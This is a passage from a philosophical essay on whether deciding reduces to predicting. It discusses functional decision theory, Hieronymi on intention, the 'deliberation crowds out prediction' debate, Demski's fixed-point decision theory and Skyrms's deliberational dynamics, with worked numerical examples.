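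To get that answer, she has to vary the algorithm and also evaluate her options as if she hadn't yet looked. In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Scott Garrabrant separates three questions: whether you think of yourself as an algorithm or a physical object, whether you suppose things evidentially or causally, and whether you use what you have learned or choose the policy that looked best beforehand. He thinks functional decision theory is mostly about the first. If he is right, an agent has at least eight combinations to choose from.

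Schwarz thinks functional decision theory gives "insane recommendations". Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep it quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. According to the theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed isn't one of your options.

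A defender can reply that refusing is part of a policy that does well overall and rarely leads to ruin. How rare ruin has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a fraction e of those who would refuse. Payers lose $1 each and refusers lose an average of $1,000,000 × e, so refusing is the better policy only if e is less than one in a million. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement here "from neutral premises".

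The example also shows that evaluating an option under this theory is very different from predicting its result. Schwarz points out that refusing looks good because of the cases in which no blackmail occurs and there is nothing to refuse. The agent therefore evaluates an act by situations in which she doesn't perform it.

His more technical objection is to the supposition itself. An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the algorithm outputs "take one box", then supposing that it outputs "take both" is like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a falsehood, including any claim about what the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out probabilities under such a supposition, and they treat this as the main open question for their theory.

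Schwarz suggests avoiding this by supposing "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes here". That could be true of some possible agent, so it involves no contradiction. Alternatively, a defender could rely on ordinary evidence that two processes give the same answers, as we do when we expect two calculators to agree. This seems workable for exact copies but is harder with people who are only somewhat alike. In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Nick Beckstead asks how he could estimate how many extra votes his candidate gets when he decides to vote, beyond the standard answer of one. Demski would look at how strongly other people's decisions correlate with Beckstead's, and then at how much stronger the correlation gets if we forget "some" relevant information. He calls that adjustment ad hoc. Deciding how much to forget isn't part of prediction, although measuring the correlation is.

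Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that agents who follow functional decision theory end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on which cases we count. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do much better. The theory looks good only if we also count the cases where its followers avoid blackmail.

Schwarz adds a case where a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he values existing. So under the theory he should have children and be miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his position would have no children and be happier. A defender of functional decision theory can object that a causal decision theorist whose father had also been one might never have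 existed. But the man in Schwarz's case does exist, and his father's decision is long past.

Schwarz would rather change what agents care about. Under causal decision theory, the victim should refuse the blackmailer if she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, and twins should both stay silent if they care about each other's prison sentences as much as their own. Someone who saw only the refusal couldn't tell whether the victim was proud or had supposed a different output for her algorithm.

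## Predicting one's own choice and making it

Whichever reading of "suppose" an agent uses, she has a predicted result for each option and must still choose one. A defender of the reduction thesis might argue that this choice is also a prediction. When the commuter decides to take her umbrella, she also comes to expect that she will take it. If deciding is just coming to expect this, then prediction accounts for the choice as well as the information behind it.

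### Two questions about one future

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes predicting what one will do from intending to do it, which counts against this idea. A student who says she is going to fail an exam is normally estimating her chances. But she may mean that she plans to fail on purpose, and then it is no use assuring her that she knows the subject well.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, develops the distinction using an image from the philosopher Stuart Hampshire of two routes to a view of one's future. Suppose you are about to play a match. You can ask whether you *will* lose, as you could ask about anybody, and answer by looking at evidence, such as how good your opponent is. Or you can ask whether *to* lose, and answer by considering the reasons for throwing the match. Concluding from the evidence that you will lose gives you a belief, while settling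 on losing gives you an intention. Either way, you now see a future in which you lose, but your reasons for seeing it are quite different.

Hieronymi then adapts a case from Christine Korsgaard to show that prediction alone never constitutes a decision. A woman volunteers for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists implant a chip in her brain that lets them control her thoughts. They promise not to make her do anything out of character, and they tell her they will send her for a walk around campus at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will walk.

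Her prediction won't make her walk. If the scientists simply moved her legs, she wouldn't be walking intentionally. To make her walk intentionally, they have to make her decide to walk, and expecting to make a decision isn't the same as making it. When she decides, she will be thinking about whatever seems good about a walk, not about how reliable the chip is.

This seems to refute the idea that deciding is predicting one's own act. It is a weaker objection to the original reduction thesis, which is about predicting *outcomes*. The volunteer's reasons for walking might well be predictions about what a walk would bring, for example that the fresh air would do her good. But even when she has made all these predictions, she still has to decide whether to go.

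### Certain but undecided

Many philosophers have also concluded from cases like this one that prediction and decision belong to separate "standpoints". On this view, which descends from Kant, you can't sensibly decide about something while you regard it as certain. Hieronymi thinks the view confuses something's being certain with its being impervious to your efforts.

Everyone's eventual death is certain and outside their control, so they can only plan around it. But suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, and nothing you do will change that chance. The illness is uncertain, but deciding whether to get it is still pointless. Now suppose you are certain that you will accept a job offer, because you know what you care about and what will persuade you. This outcome depends entirely on your decision, so it would be absurd to wait for it to happen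 as you would with death.

An opponent can say that if you are that sure about the job, you have already decided. Hieronymi concedes that if you predict your choice by going over the considerations that will persuade you, they will probably persuade you as you go. She therefore looks for cases where the certainty has another source. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement enough to be sure as well. The decision is complicated and momentous, and you don't yet see the reasons as your friend says you will. As you come to see them, you don't need to forget what she said, and if anything you become more confident that she knows you well.

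In another of her examples, you pay the neuroscientists to make you decide, every day at 7:30, to take a morning walk. One cold morning at 7:15, you decide to stay on the couch, but you still expect the scientists to change your mind. At 7:30, you think that you may as well go. At 7:15, you had decided to stay but predicted that you would go, which is hard to explain if deciding and predicting are the same thing.

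Hieronymi argues that you can settle a yes-or-no question without taking both answers seriously, as you can settle whether twice two is four without imagining a world where it isn't. This is a reply to the opponent, who might insist that deciding requires seeing two possible futures, so that neither can be certain. The future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on your decision, and you can still be certain of it if you are certain what you will decide. This seems right, although the adoption case is more convincing if "sure" means very confident, because someone with no doubt at all might find it hard to take the deliberation seriously.

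Predictions about yourself can also be reasons for a decision. A whistle-blower may come forward partly because she knows her resolve will hold. Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, expects that if he agrees to write a review, he will never write it. It would be best for him to accept and write it, but he should probably decline.

Stephen White's example of Pierre shows that an accurate self-prediction can still be a bad reason to act. Pierre has learned a friend's embarrassing secret. He is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let it out eventually, so he tells it now to impress the popular crowd. In a variant, he tells it now to avoid blurting it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm. White finds the variant acceptable but not the original, because we shouldn't use our expected failings to gain benefits that a better person would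 have to forgo. Hieronymi puts it slightly differently, arguing that a fallback plan should still respect the reasons you would act on if you could count on yourself.

Both Pierres may be right about what they will do. If the secret is coming out anyway, telling it now could easily have the higher expected utility in the original case too, since Pierre gains popularity and loses little. So if White and Hieronymi are right, good predictions don't prevent every kind of bad choice. A defender of the reduction thesis can answer that Pierre breaks a rule of friendship rather than of rational choice, or that he ought to give loyalty more weight. The second answer works only if Pierre can still preserve some loyalty by waiting, and he thinks he can't.

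### Intentions as beliefs

Some philosophers, including David Velleman, Kieran Setiya, Berislav Marušić and John Schwenkler, have defended versions of the view that an intention is, or at least involves, a belief about what one is doing or will do. If they are right, the defender can say that deciding to walk is forming a kind of prediction.

The best argument for the view that intentions are beliefs is that it explains why intentions have to be consistent with one another. You can want to be in Paris at noon and also want to be in Rome then, but you can't sensibly intend both. Beliefs already have to be consistent, so if intentions are beliefs, they need no separate rule. The view also explains why it sounds odd to say "I'm going to walk to work, but I don't believe I will."

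In one apparent counterexample, from Donald Davidson, a man presses hard on his pen, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, without being confident that he is succeeding. A defender of the view can reply that the man believes he is trying, or that he has some lower degree of belief that he is succeeding.

The more serious objection concerns evidence. Suppose the commuter usually takes the bus, but at breakfast she decides to walk because it would be pleasant. If this decision is a belief, her reason for believing that she will walk is that walking would be pleasant. If she believed that her bus would be on time because that would be pleasant, we would call it wishful thinking.

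One reply is that her belief about walking, unlike her belief about the bus, helps to make itself true. She has no good evidence for it beforehand, but once she has formed it, her own intention is evidence. Hieronymi defends the step from reasons for acting to a view of the future differently. She thinks we have a default entitlement to rely on our own agency. Until something shows us to be wrong, we can conclude directly from our reasons for walking that we will walk, without first checking how reliably we do what we decide.

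The qualification "until something shows us to be wrong" matters, because people often have evidence that they won't do what they resolve to do. Marušić argues that when you plan something difficult, you should treat such evidence as a sign of how hard it will be, and not use it to predict whether you will succeed. Hieronymi thinks you can use it for both. Her view seems more sensible, since Procrastinate's colleagues will suffer if he plans carefully but ignores his record. She admits, though, that she may then have to answer the problem Marušić was trying to solve.

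Whichever reply works, this view helps the defender of the reduction thesis less than it seems to. On this view, a decision is a belief about the future, but the agent forms it by considering the reasons for walking. An observer with all the evidence available at breakfast might rationally have predicted that the commuter would take the bus. The commuter could have agreed with the observer about all of that evidence and still decided to walk. So even if deciding is a way of predicting, one can't decide by following the evidence alone.

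In a related dispute on LessWrong, one side claimed that the truth of "I will go to the beach this evening" is up to the agent, so truth can't guide the belief. The post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* replies that this belief is no more special than "it will rain this evening". It can turn out false if a tsunami washes the sand away, you catch a cold, or you no longer feel like going. The belief seems to determine its own truth only if you first believe that you will go and then decide to go as a result. In the comments, the post's author says that you normally decide first, and your decision causes the belief.

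One commenter objected that the future may not be fixed, so there may not yet be a fact for the belief to match. The post mentions a deterministic answer, shminux's view that deciding is learning which world one lives in, but its main argument doesn't need this. An undetermined future would be as much of a problem for predictions of rain. The post seems right that beliefs about one's own acts are true or false in the ordinary way. But a forecaster can predict rain from evidence she has before it falls. If the belief about the beach comes from the decision, the decision came first and can't consist in having the belief.

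### Betting on one's own act

Other decision theorists hold that a deliberating agent should make no prediction about her choice, not even a probabilistic one. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that the agent assigns none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she assigns them no probabilities.

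The main arguments for the strong thesis assume that someone's probability for an event is her betting rate, meaning the price she considers fair for a bet on that event divided by what the bet pays if she wins. If 70 cents is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7.

On Rabinowicz's reconstruction, Spohn points out that bets on one's own acts don't work like this. Taking the umbrella is worth 7.7 to the commuter and leaving it is worth 7.0. Suppose someone offers her a bet on *leaving* it, with a price and a payout in units of utility. If the bet costs 2 and pays 3, her net gain from winning is 1, so she can accept, leave the umbrella and get 8.0, which is more than 7.7. If the bet costs 1 and pays 1.5, winning gets her only 7.5, so she should refuse. The price is two thirds of the payout in both cases, but her choice depends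 only on whether the net gain is above 0.7. She therefore has no betting rate and, by the assumption, no probability.

Rabinowicz replies that accepting a bet on an act isn't the same as deciding to perform it. The first bet is attractive only if the agent is confident that she will then leave the umbrella. To be certain of this, she would have to be certain that she will choose rationally and so won't choose an option she knows to be worse. That certainty would contradict the weak thesis, which Spohn presumably wants to keep.

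Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, avoids this reply by combining the bet and the act into one choice. Suppose the bet pays 1 if the commuter *takes* the umbrella. She now has four options, since she can accept or refuse the bet and take or leave the umbrella. If she accepts at price P and takes the umbrella, she gets

7.7 + 1 − P.

This is at least 7.7 as long as P is no more than 1, so she can pay up to the full payout without loss. Levi then argues as follows:

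1. Her fair betting rate for taking the umbrella is 1.
2. If her probability is her betting rate, she is certain that she will take it.
3. An option that she is certain she won't choose isn't available to her, so taking the umbrella is her only option.
4. The same would happen in every decision, so the options available to her would always be just the ones that her selection rule permits.

A rule that never excludes any option can't guide choice. Levi avoids this by concluding that the agent shouldn't have probabilities for her options. She could have them, and he doesn't claim that this would be incoherent, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" because she couldn't use them to calculate expected utilities.

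### Testing the premises

Rabinowicz first questioned whether Levi's calculation measures a betting rate at all. Being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be glad to swerve and accelerate, but if he has any doubt that he will swerve, he shouldn't accelerate. Likewise, the commuter may be willing to accept the bet and take the umbrella without being willing to accept the bet by itself. Levi answered that the combination is an option by hypothesis, so there can be no doubt about whether she will carry it out. If she considers the bet by itself, he said, she is no longer deliberating about the umbrella.

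Even if Levi is right about that, it is doubtful that a betting rate measures how likely she thinks she is to take the umbrella, because the offer of the bet gives her a new reason to take it. Rabinowicz concludes that we should loosen the connection between probabilities and bets instead of giving up the probabilities. James Joyce agrees, and says in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that Levi's arguments depend on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

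Rabinowicz also describes a way of betting that, at least in principle, wouldn't change the agent's motives. The commuter agrees to a price C and a payout S, but the other party will choose whether she buys or sells the bet. If p is her probability of taking the umbrella, buying is worth pS − C and selling is worth C − pS, so one of them is negative unless C = pS. If she has no idea which she will have to do and judges the deal by the worse of the two, she will agree only if C/S is exactly p. Since she doesn't know whether she will profit from taking the umbrella or from leaving it, the deal gives her no reason to do either. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never that uncertain about the other party's choice, so this isn't a practical way to find out their probabilities. But it shows that probabilities for one's own options can be connected to betting without the trouble that Spohn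 and Levi describe.

Hájek disputes the rest of Levi's argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Even a rational agent needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about her own rationality is never conclusive. And if she is certain, she may still have to work out which option is rational, and she can't rule the others out until she has. If Levi means an ideal agent who sees the answer at once, she has no need to deliberate, so the thesis doesn't apply to deliberation.

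Hájek also denies that an option becomes unavailable when you are certain to reject it. If you are sure that you will order red wine, you can still order white. Hieronymi makes a similar point about the job offer, which you are certain to accept although you could turn it down. Levi uses "available" in a different sense, for options that your beliefs don't rule out. He can define the word that way, but then it isn't so bad if only permitted options are available, because the agent may have become certain what to do by applying the selection rule.

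Spohn has a simpler argument, which doesn't mention bets. An agent picks the act she likes best, however probable it is, so probabilities of acts have no role in her decision. The formula for expected utility supports him, because it includes the probability of each outcome given an act but no probability for the act itself. Rabinowicz replies that even if these probabilities are useless, there is no reason to get rid of them if they are harmless. He also thinks they have uses. An agent can spend less time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. The probabilities also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. In the story Death in Damascus, a man believes that Death has correctly predicted which of two cities he will go to and is waiting there. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely it seems that Death is in Aleppo, and the better Damascus looks.

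The strong thesis also rules out far more predictions than it appears to. Suppose the commuter will certainly stay dry if she takes the umbrella and has a 0.3 chance of a soaking if she leaves it. If she thinks there is a 0.06 chance that she will get soaked today, it follows that her probability of leaving the umbrella is

0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2.

By the strong thesis, she can't have that probability while she deliberates, so she can't have one for getting soaked either. Defenders of the thesis accept consequences of this kind. Hájek finds them hard to believe, and he adds others. Someone who has had a probability all week for ordering red wine would lose it on opening the wine list, without any new evidence, and get it back after ordering. And people can surely judge, while reading the list, that they are more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

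Levi thinks the thesis has consequences for Newcomb's problem too. He takes the problem to specify how likely the agent is to take one box *given* each prediction, say 99% if the predictor expected one box and 1% if he expected both. To calculate how likely the opaque box is to be full if she takes one box, she also needs the probability that the predictor expected one box. If that is 50%, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, but if it is 1%, the box is only 50% likely to be full. Once she has a probability for the prediction, she can also calculate one for her own choice (50% and about 2% respectively), which the thesis rules out. Levi concludes that this isn't a proper decision problem. But in the version given earlier, the 99% is the probability of a correct prediction given each choice, so the agent can use it without assigning a probability to her own choice.

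Part of the dispute may be about what "probability" means. Spohn and Levi have a good case that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her options if a probability is by definition something that guides bets and choices, but not if it is just how strongly she expects something. According to Hájek, Huw Price has suggested that the agent has such probabilities but that they are "muted" and don't guide her decision. Hájek describes this as a retreat from the thesis, since muted probabilities are still probabilities.

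Another defence of the thesis appeals to what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. Likewise, if someone asks the commuter whether she will take the umbrella, she will normally consider whether to take it, and her answer will be a decision, with no obvious place for a separate estimate. This seems to describe the usual case well, and it is close to Hieronymi's concession that people who predict by going over their reasons tend to decide along the way. But it doesn't cover Hieronymi's adoption case, where you believe a friend who tells you what you will do, although you haven't yet made up your mind.

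Neither side of this debate supports the idea that deciding is predicting one's own act. Spohn and Levi hold that a deliberating agent has no useful prediction of her act, so on their view deciding can't consist in making one. Their critics hold that she can have one before she decides, which would make the prediction separate from the decision. On Joyce's view, as Hájek reports it, an agent's volition provides evidence of what she will do that outweighs any evidence an onlooker could use to predict her. She comes to know better than anyone what she will do by making up her mind.

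### What an agent can simply do

These arguments assume that "take the umbrella" is an option. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, doubts that options are ordinary acts. He discusses Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin condition. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but Jill doesn't know which is which. She should give drug A. If "cure the patient" were one of her options, it would be better than giving drug A. In a sense she *can* cure him, since she can give the right drug, but she doesn't know how.

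So an option has to be something Jill can be certain of doing just by deciding to do it. "Give drug A" fails this test, because somebody might have swapped the contents of the packets. "Open the packet" fails too, because she might be about to have a seizure. That leaves only special acts of trying or willing, which Schwarz calls "willings".

We also assess options by what they would lead to, not by what would have caused them. If Jack can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000, he would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it. Schwarz thinks we treat choices as interventions from outside the natural order, although we know they have causes. Together, these habits of thought suggest an agent with an infallible power to will things, which no prior cause explains. He says this picture "looks crazy" to him.

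He then explains why we might have it anyway, by designing a robot. A signal down a red wire normally raises the robot's left arm, but if a wall is in the way, it presses the arm against the wall. The robot therefore shouldn't choose between acts such as "raise the arm". Schwarz instead gives it a list of basic commands, X₁, X₂ and so on, and a database of what each is likely to cause in different conditions, which it can learn by trying the commands out. When it chooses X₂, the signal goes down the red wire and the database records X₂ as certain.

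Such a robot knows which command it has given without having to observe its arm. It also assumes that every command is available, because doubting this would be of little use to it. Schwarz suggests leaving information about what causes the robot's choices out of its database. Otherwise it might choose X₂ merely because X₂ would be a sign of a better past, much as Jack might hire the limousine as a sign of being rich. The robot's choices would then look to it like interventions from nowhere, although they would be electrical events with ordinary causes. Schwarz suspects that evolution designed us in roughly this way, and he calls willings a useful fiction.

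This account fits the original reduction thesis quite well. The database predicts what each command would lead to, and the robot's goals determine how good that would be. The account doesn't fit the idea that deciding is predicting one's own act, because the robot becomes certain of X₂ as a result of choosing it. As with AIXI, the separation is a design choice and proves nothing about people. But the design offers a reason, independent of betting, to leave self-predictions out of deliberation, because an agent that ignores the causes of its choices won't waste those choices on trying to improve the past.

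Schwarz's robot could still have the kind of prediction that Hieronymi's volunteer had. If its engineers told it that it would choose X₂ at noon, it could store that in the database and believe it, but no current would go down the red wire until it chose X₂.

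## Choosing among predictions that make themselves true

If engineers rewired Schwarz's robot so that predicting X₂ was enough to send the current, the robot would act by predicting its own act, with no separate step of choosing. Abram Demski's *FixDT* develops this idea into a decision theory. The name, short for "fixed-point decision theory", comes from Scott Garrabrant, whom Demski also credits with many of the ideas.

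### Beliefs that change what they describe

In the Harry Potter books, a child has to believe she can walk through a wall to reach her train. If she expects to get through, she does, and if she expects to hit the wall, she hits it. Either belief makes itself true, so she may as well hold the one that gets her to the train. But decision theories normally start from probabilities the agent already has, so they give her no way to choose the useful belief.

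Demski's agent starts with a function f instead. For any probability p that the agent might adopt, f(p) is the probability that would then hold, by the agent's own lights. If its beliefs made no difference to the world, f(p) would be the same for every p. (In general, p stands for a whole probability distribution over ways the world could be.) The agent must then settle on a p that meets two conditions:

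- The epistemic constraint: p must be a fixed point, which means that f(p) = p.
- The instrumental constraint: among the fixed points, p must have the highest expected utility.

Some functions have no fixed point, such as the one for the sentence "The agent's probability for this sentence is below ½." If the agent adopts a probability below ½, the sentence is true, so f(p) is 1. If it adopts ½ or more, the sentence is false, so f(p) is 0. Demski therefore requires f to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point. A continuous f can still fall steeply from 1 to 0 around ½, but it has to cross the line f(p) = p as it falls. He defends the requirement on the grounds that agents can know themselves only with limited precision.

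To turn this into a theory of action, Demski imagines a robot whose motor reacts to the robot's own probability that the motor will run. He describes a reaction with fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. One curve that fits is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Say that the robot gets a utility of 1 if the motor runs and 0 if it doesn't:

| Probability the robot adopts | Probability that the motor then runs | Accurate? | Expected utility |
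|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | No | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | No | 0.648 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |

Accuracy rules out 0.3 and 0.6 but allows 0, 0.5 and 1. A stricter standard that penalises the square of the error doesn't help much. The expected penalty at a fixed point is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. A robot that chose predictions only for accuracy might avoid 0.5, but it would have no reason to prefer running its motor to leaving it off.

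The instrumental constraint makes the robot adopt 1 by applying a utility function and taking the highest value. So FixDT has all the parts of a choice, with the fixed points as the options and f as the outcome model. *Agents as webs of beliefs*, a 2026 post that builds on Demski's, objects that picking the best fixed point "reintroduces the ugly argmax" that treating acts as beliefs was supposed to remove. The agent also has to find every fixed point before it can act.

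The theory does remove one decision, though. An ordinary agent with beliefs like the child's would have to decide first on its probabilities and then on an act. Demski's robot decides only on its probabilities. It needs no special list of acts, because an act is just any part of the world that responds to its probabilities, as a typist's fingers respond to what she expects them to type and a general's troops to where he expects them to go. If this worked, it would support the claim that an agent has no extra component for turning judgements into acts. The robot would still need a norm for selecting among predictions, since adopting a probability of 0 would be a bad choice even though the prediction would be accurate.

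### What the robot can't learn

Demski himself thinks the picture fails as a complete theory. The robot needs to learn which parts of the world respond to its predictions. If the engineers have to tell it that the motor does, they have given it a list of acts after all. Learning f would be easy if the robot could try different probabilities and see the resulting f(p), but it only sees whether the motor ran.

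Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses. One is the true curve. The other, which is false, is f(p) = p/2, meaning that the motor is half as likely to run as the robot predicts. The average of the two has only one fixed point, at 0, so the robot predicts that the motor won't run, and it doesn't. Both hypotheses imply this outcome when the prediction is 0, so neither loses weight, and the robot makes the same prediction forever.

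With these curves, the false hypothesis keeps the robot from the useful fixed point whenever it has more than a fifth of the weight. If it has a tenth, the robot can adopt a probability of about 0.94. The motor then runs 99% of the time, which soon discredits the false hypothesis, under which it would run 47% of the time. So the robot can learn about a fixed point near the ones it visits, but it may never visit the useful one.

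This is the same problem as the unopened door. Demski compares it to a way of manipulating futarchy, a proposed form of government in which betting markets estimate the results of each policy and the government adopts the one with the best estimate. A trader who dislikes a policy can bet heavily that it would be a disaster. The government then rejects the policy, the market cancels the bets, and the trader gets his money back without his claim being tested. Demski thinks Caspar Oesterheld's work on decision markets may contain the best remedy, but he has no proposal for combining it with FixDT.

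### Accurate and getting worse

The robot's fixed points also differ in stability. If it predicts 0.6, the motor runs about 65% of the time. If it corrects its prediction to match, the motor runs 72% of the time, and further corrections raise this to 80% and then 90%. The fixed point at 0.5 is repelling because repeated correction moves nearby predictions away from it, while those at 0 and 1 are attracting because correction moves nearby predictions closer.

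Demski argues that agents can probably learn attracting fixed points. Near such a point, hypotheses that push the prediction closer to it keep turning out right, so they gain weight, whereas near a repelling point they keep turning out wrong. He presents this as a reason for pessimism, not a proof. Fortunately for our robot, 1 is attracting. With a different motor, 0 and 1 could be repelling and 0.5 attracting, and the robot would learn only the prediction 0.5, which leaves the motor's behaviour to chance.

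Demski's imaginary Popular News Network, which reports on failing banks, does worse. Its forecasts can cause or prevent bank runs. The network tries to report as accurately as it can, and when several forecasts would be accurate, it picks the one with the fewest runs. But about 5% more runs happen than it forecasts. If each week's forecast repeats the previous week's count, a forecast of 20 leads to 21 runs, then to 22, and after 15 weeks the count has more than doubled. A forecast of no runs would be accurate, but it is a repelling point, so the reporters' honest efforts to satisfy the epistemic constraint move their forecasts away from it and lead to more runs.

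One reader of the post doesn't see what is so bad about keeping to attracting points, and sketches how an agent could use them to learn what it controls. The agent watches two switches. One responds to the agent's predictions and the other behaves like a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With the response curve in the sketch, the agent can start by giving each switch a 68% chance of being up. The switch it controls will then be up about 85% of the time and the other half the time, so the agent soon learns which one it controls. If the ends of the curve were repelling, the only accurate starting prediction would be 50% for both switches, and the agent would have no choice to make.

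This is a good answer to the worry that the agent can't learn at all. It doesn't help the bank reporters, because their attracting point is the one they want to avoid.

### Biasing the motor

Perhaps engineers could build motors that make good fixed points attracting. A motor that copied the robot's probability would make every probability a fixed point, none of them attracting. Suppose instead that the motor sets the chance of success halfway between the robot's probability and 1, so that f(p) = (1 + p)/2. Then a probability of 0.5 leads to 0.75, and the only fixed point is 1, which is attracting. The robot can't learn to leave the motor off, but that isn't something it wants to do. Demski takes the idea from active inference, a theory in which agents act by predicting that they will succeed.

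His objection is that the motor now needs a small decision theory, because it has to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones and favor the good ones. The more strongly it favors them, the more of the desirable fixed points the robot can learn. But then the engineers might as well have the motor perform the best act given the robot's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory.

The objection seems right, and it is a problem for the reduction thesis as well as for FixDT. An observer who looked only at the robot's predictions would find no selection rule and might conclude that the robot had none, even though the engineers had built one into the motor.

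The news network could bias its forecasts instead. If its executives cut each forecast by 10%, an honest forecast of 20 becomes 18, about 19 runs follow, and the count starts to fall. Demski objects that the announced numbers are no longer calibrated, so it isn't clear why anyone should call them probabilities, and that viewers who notice the bias will read 18 as 20 and behave as before. Whether biasing the forecasts works depends on how the world detects the agent's probabilities, which FixDT doesn't specify.

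### Plans that feel like predictions

People may work a little like Demski's robot. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky describes a trick he occasionally uses to get up in the morning. He loads an image of himself getting out of bed into the part of his mind that holds his next movements, and a few seconds later he gets up. Although the image feels like a prediction, he says its actual role is "as a controller", so he treats it as a plan he is free to change.

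He insists that he isn't talking himself into believing he will get up, even as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because he keeps questions of fact separate from what it would be useful to believe. He concedes that people who talk themselves into such beliefs may succeed, since the belief can overwrite the image that controls their movements.

Yudkowsky thinks the brain reuses some of its prediction machinery to send control signals, much as the body uses superoxide, a dangerously reactive by-product of metabolism, as a signal. He considers this an accident of biology that doesn't make planning a kind of prediction. The chess computer Deep Blue kept planning and prediction separate and played very well.

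Deep Blue is a fair counterexample to the claim that planning must be prediction, but it doesn't rule out an agent that combines the two. The trick comes from one man's introspection, and he expects almost nobody to recognise it.

*Agents as webs of beliefs* argues that if our acts are self-fulfilling predictions, judging an act to be best isn't enough to bring it about, because we also have to expect to do it. Old habits, bad memories and a person's sense of who she is all affect that expectation. This would explain why people procrastinate, and why a former alcoholic might work hard at thinking of himself as sober. As psychology, this is speculative, though plausible. But it fits badly with the original reduction thesis, since a procrastinator can predict and value the outcomes correctly and still not act.

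### Deliberating in steps

FixDT selects the best fixed point directly, whereas the agent in Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) moves towards a fixed point gradually. Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) explains that the agent assigns a probability to each of her acts, and Skyrms calls these probabilities her state of indecision. The value of the status quo is the average utility of the acts, weighted by those probabilities. At each step she recalculates the utilities and shifts her probabilities towards acts with a higher utility than the status quo.

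One rule for doing this is the Nash map, which Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, sets out as follows:

p′(A) = (k · p(A) + cov(A)) / (k + Σ cov)

Here p(A) is her present probability of doing A, and p′(A) is her next one. The covetability of A, cov(A), is the amount by which A's utility exceeds that of the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The sum is over all her available acts. The higher k is, the more cautious she is and the more slowly she revises her probabilities.

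If the commuter starts with a 50% probability of taking her umbrella, the status quo is worth 7.35 and the umbrella's covetability is 0.35. With k = 1, her probability rises to 63%, and further steps move it towards 100%. If k were almost zero, it would approach 100% almost immediately. In her case, the Nash map leads to the option with the highest expected utility, but more slowly than choosing it directly.

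The steps of a decision procedure matter when deliberating gives the agent new information. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) discusses the standard example, Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He knows that Death has an appointment book, compiled weeks ago from reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book names the city he is in.

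Say that the predictions are 90% reliable, and that living is worth 1 and dying 0. The man uses causal decision theory, so he treats the book as something he can no longer affect. At the moment he thinks he is 80% likely to go to Aleppo. The probability that the book says Aleppo is therefore

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Going to Aleppo has a utility of 0.26 and staying in Damascus has a utility of 0.74. The status quo is worth 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.356, so the covetability of Damascus is 0.384. With k = 1, his new probability of going to Aleppo is

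0.8 / 1.384 ≈ 0.58.

That also makes Death less likely to be in Aleppo, so the utilities move closer together, to 0.44 and 0.56. His probability of going to Aleppo falls to 54% and then 52% in the next two steps, and settles at 50%, where both cities have a utility of 0.5.

He must adjust his probability cautiously. With k = 0.1, it swings from 80% to 17% and then to 85%. *Death in Damascus*, a paper named after the story, points out that an agent who switches completely at each impulse will go back and forth forever.

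At 50%, the man still hasn't acted. Armendt accepts this and says the man will have to break the tie somehow. But in *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz thinks a decision theory should connect an agent's beliefs and desires with her behaviour, not just with her beliefs about her behaviour. One could add a rule that she performs an act as soon as she is certain that she will. That would work in Newcomb's problem, where a causal decision theorist's probability of taking both boxes keeps rising, but the man in Damascus is at 50%, so the rule doesn't apply to him.

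Schwarz also doubts that 50% is always a resting point. Suppose Death foresees only 60% of firm decisions but always foresees how an undecided person ends up acting. Then the man is certain to die if he stays undecided, but has a 40% chance of living if he firmly decides to go to Aleppo. Once he has decided, though, he will think that going to Damascus would have given him a 60% chance. Schwarz isn't sure what the man should do.

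### Evidence or decision

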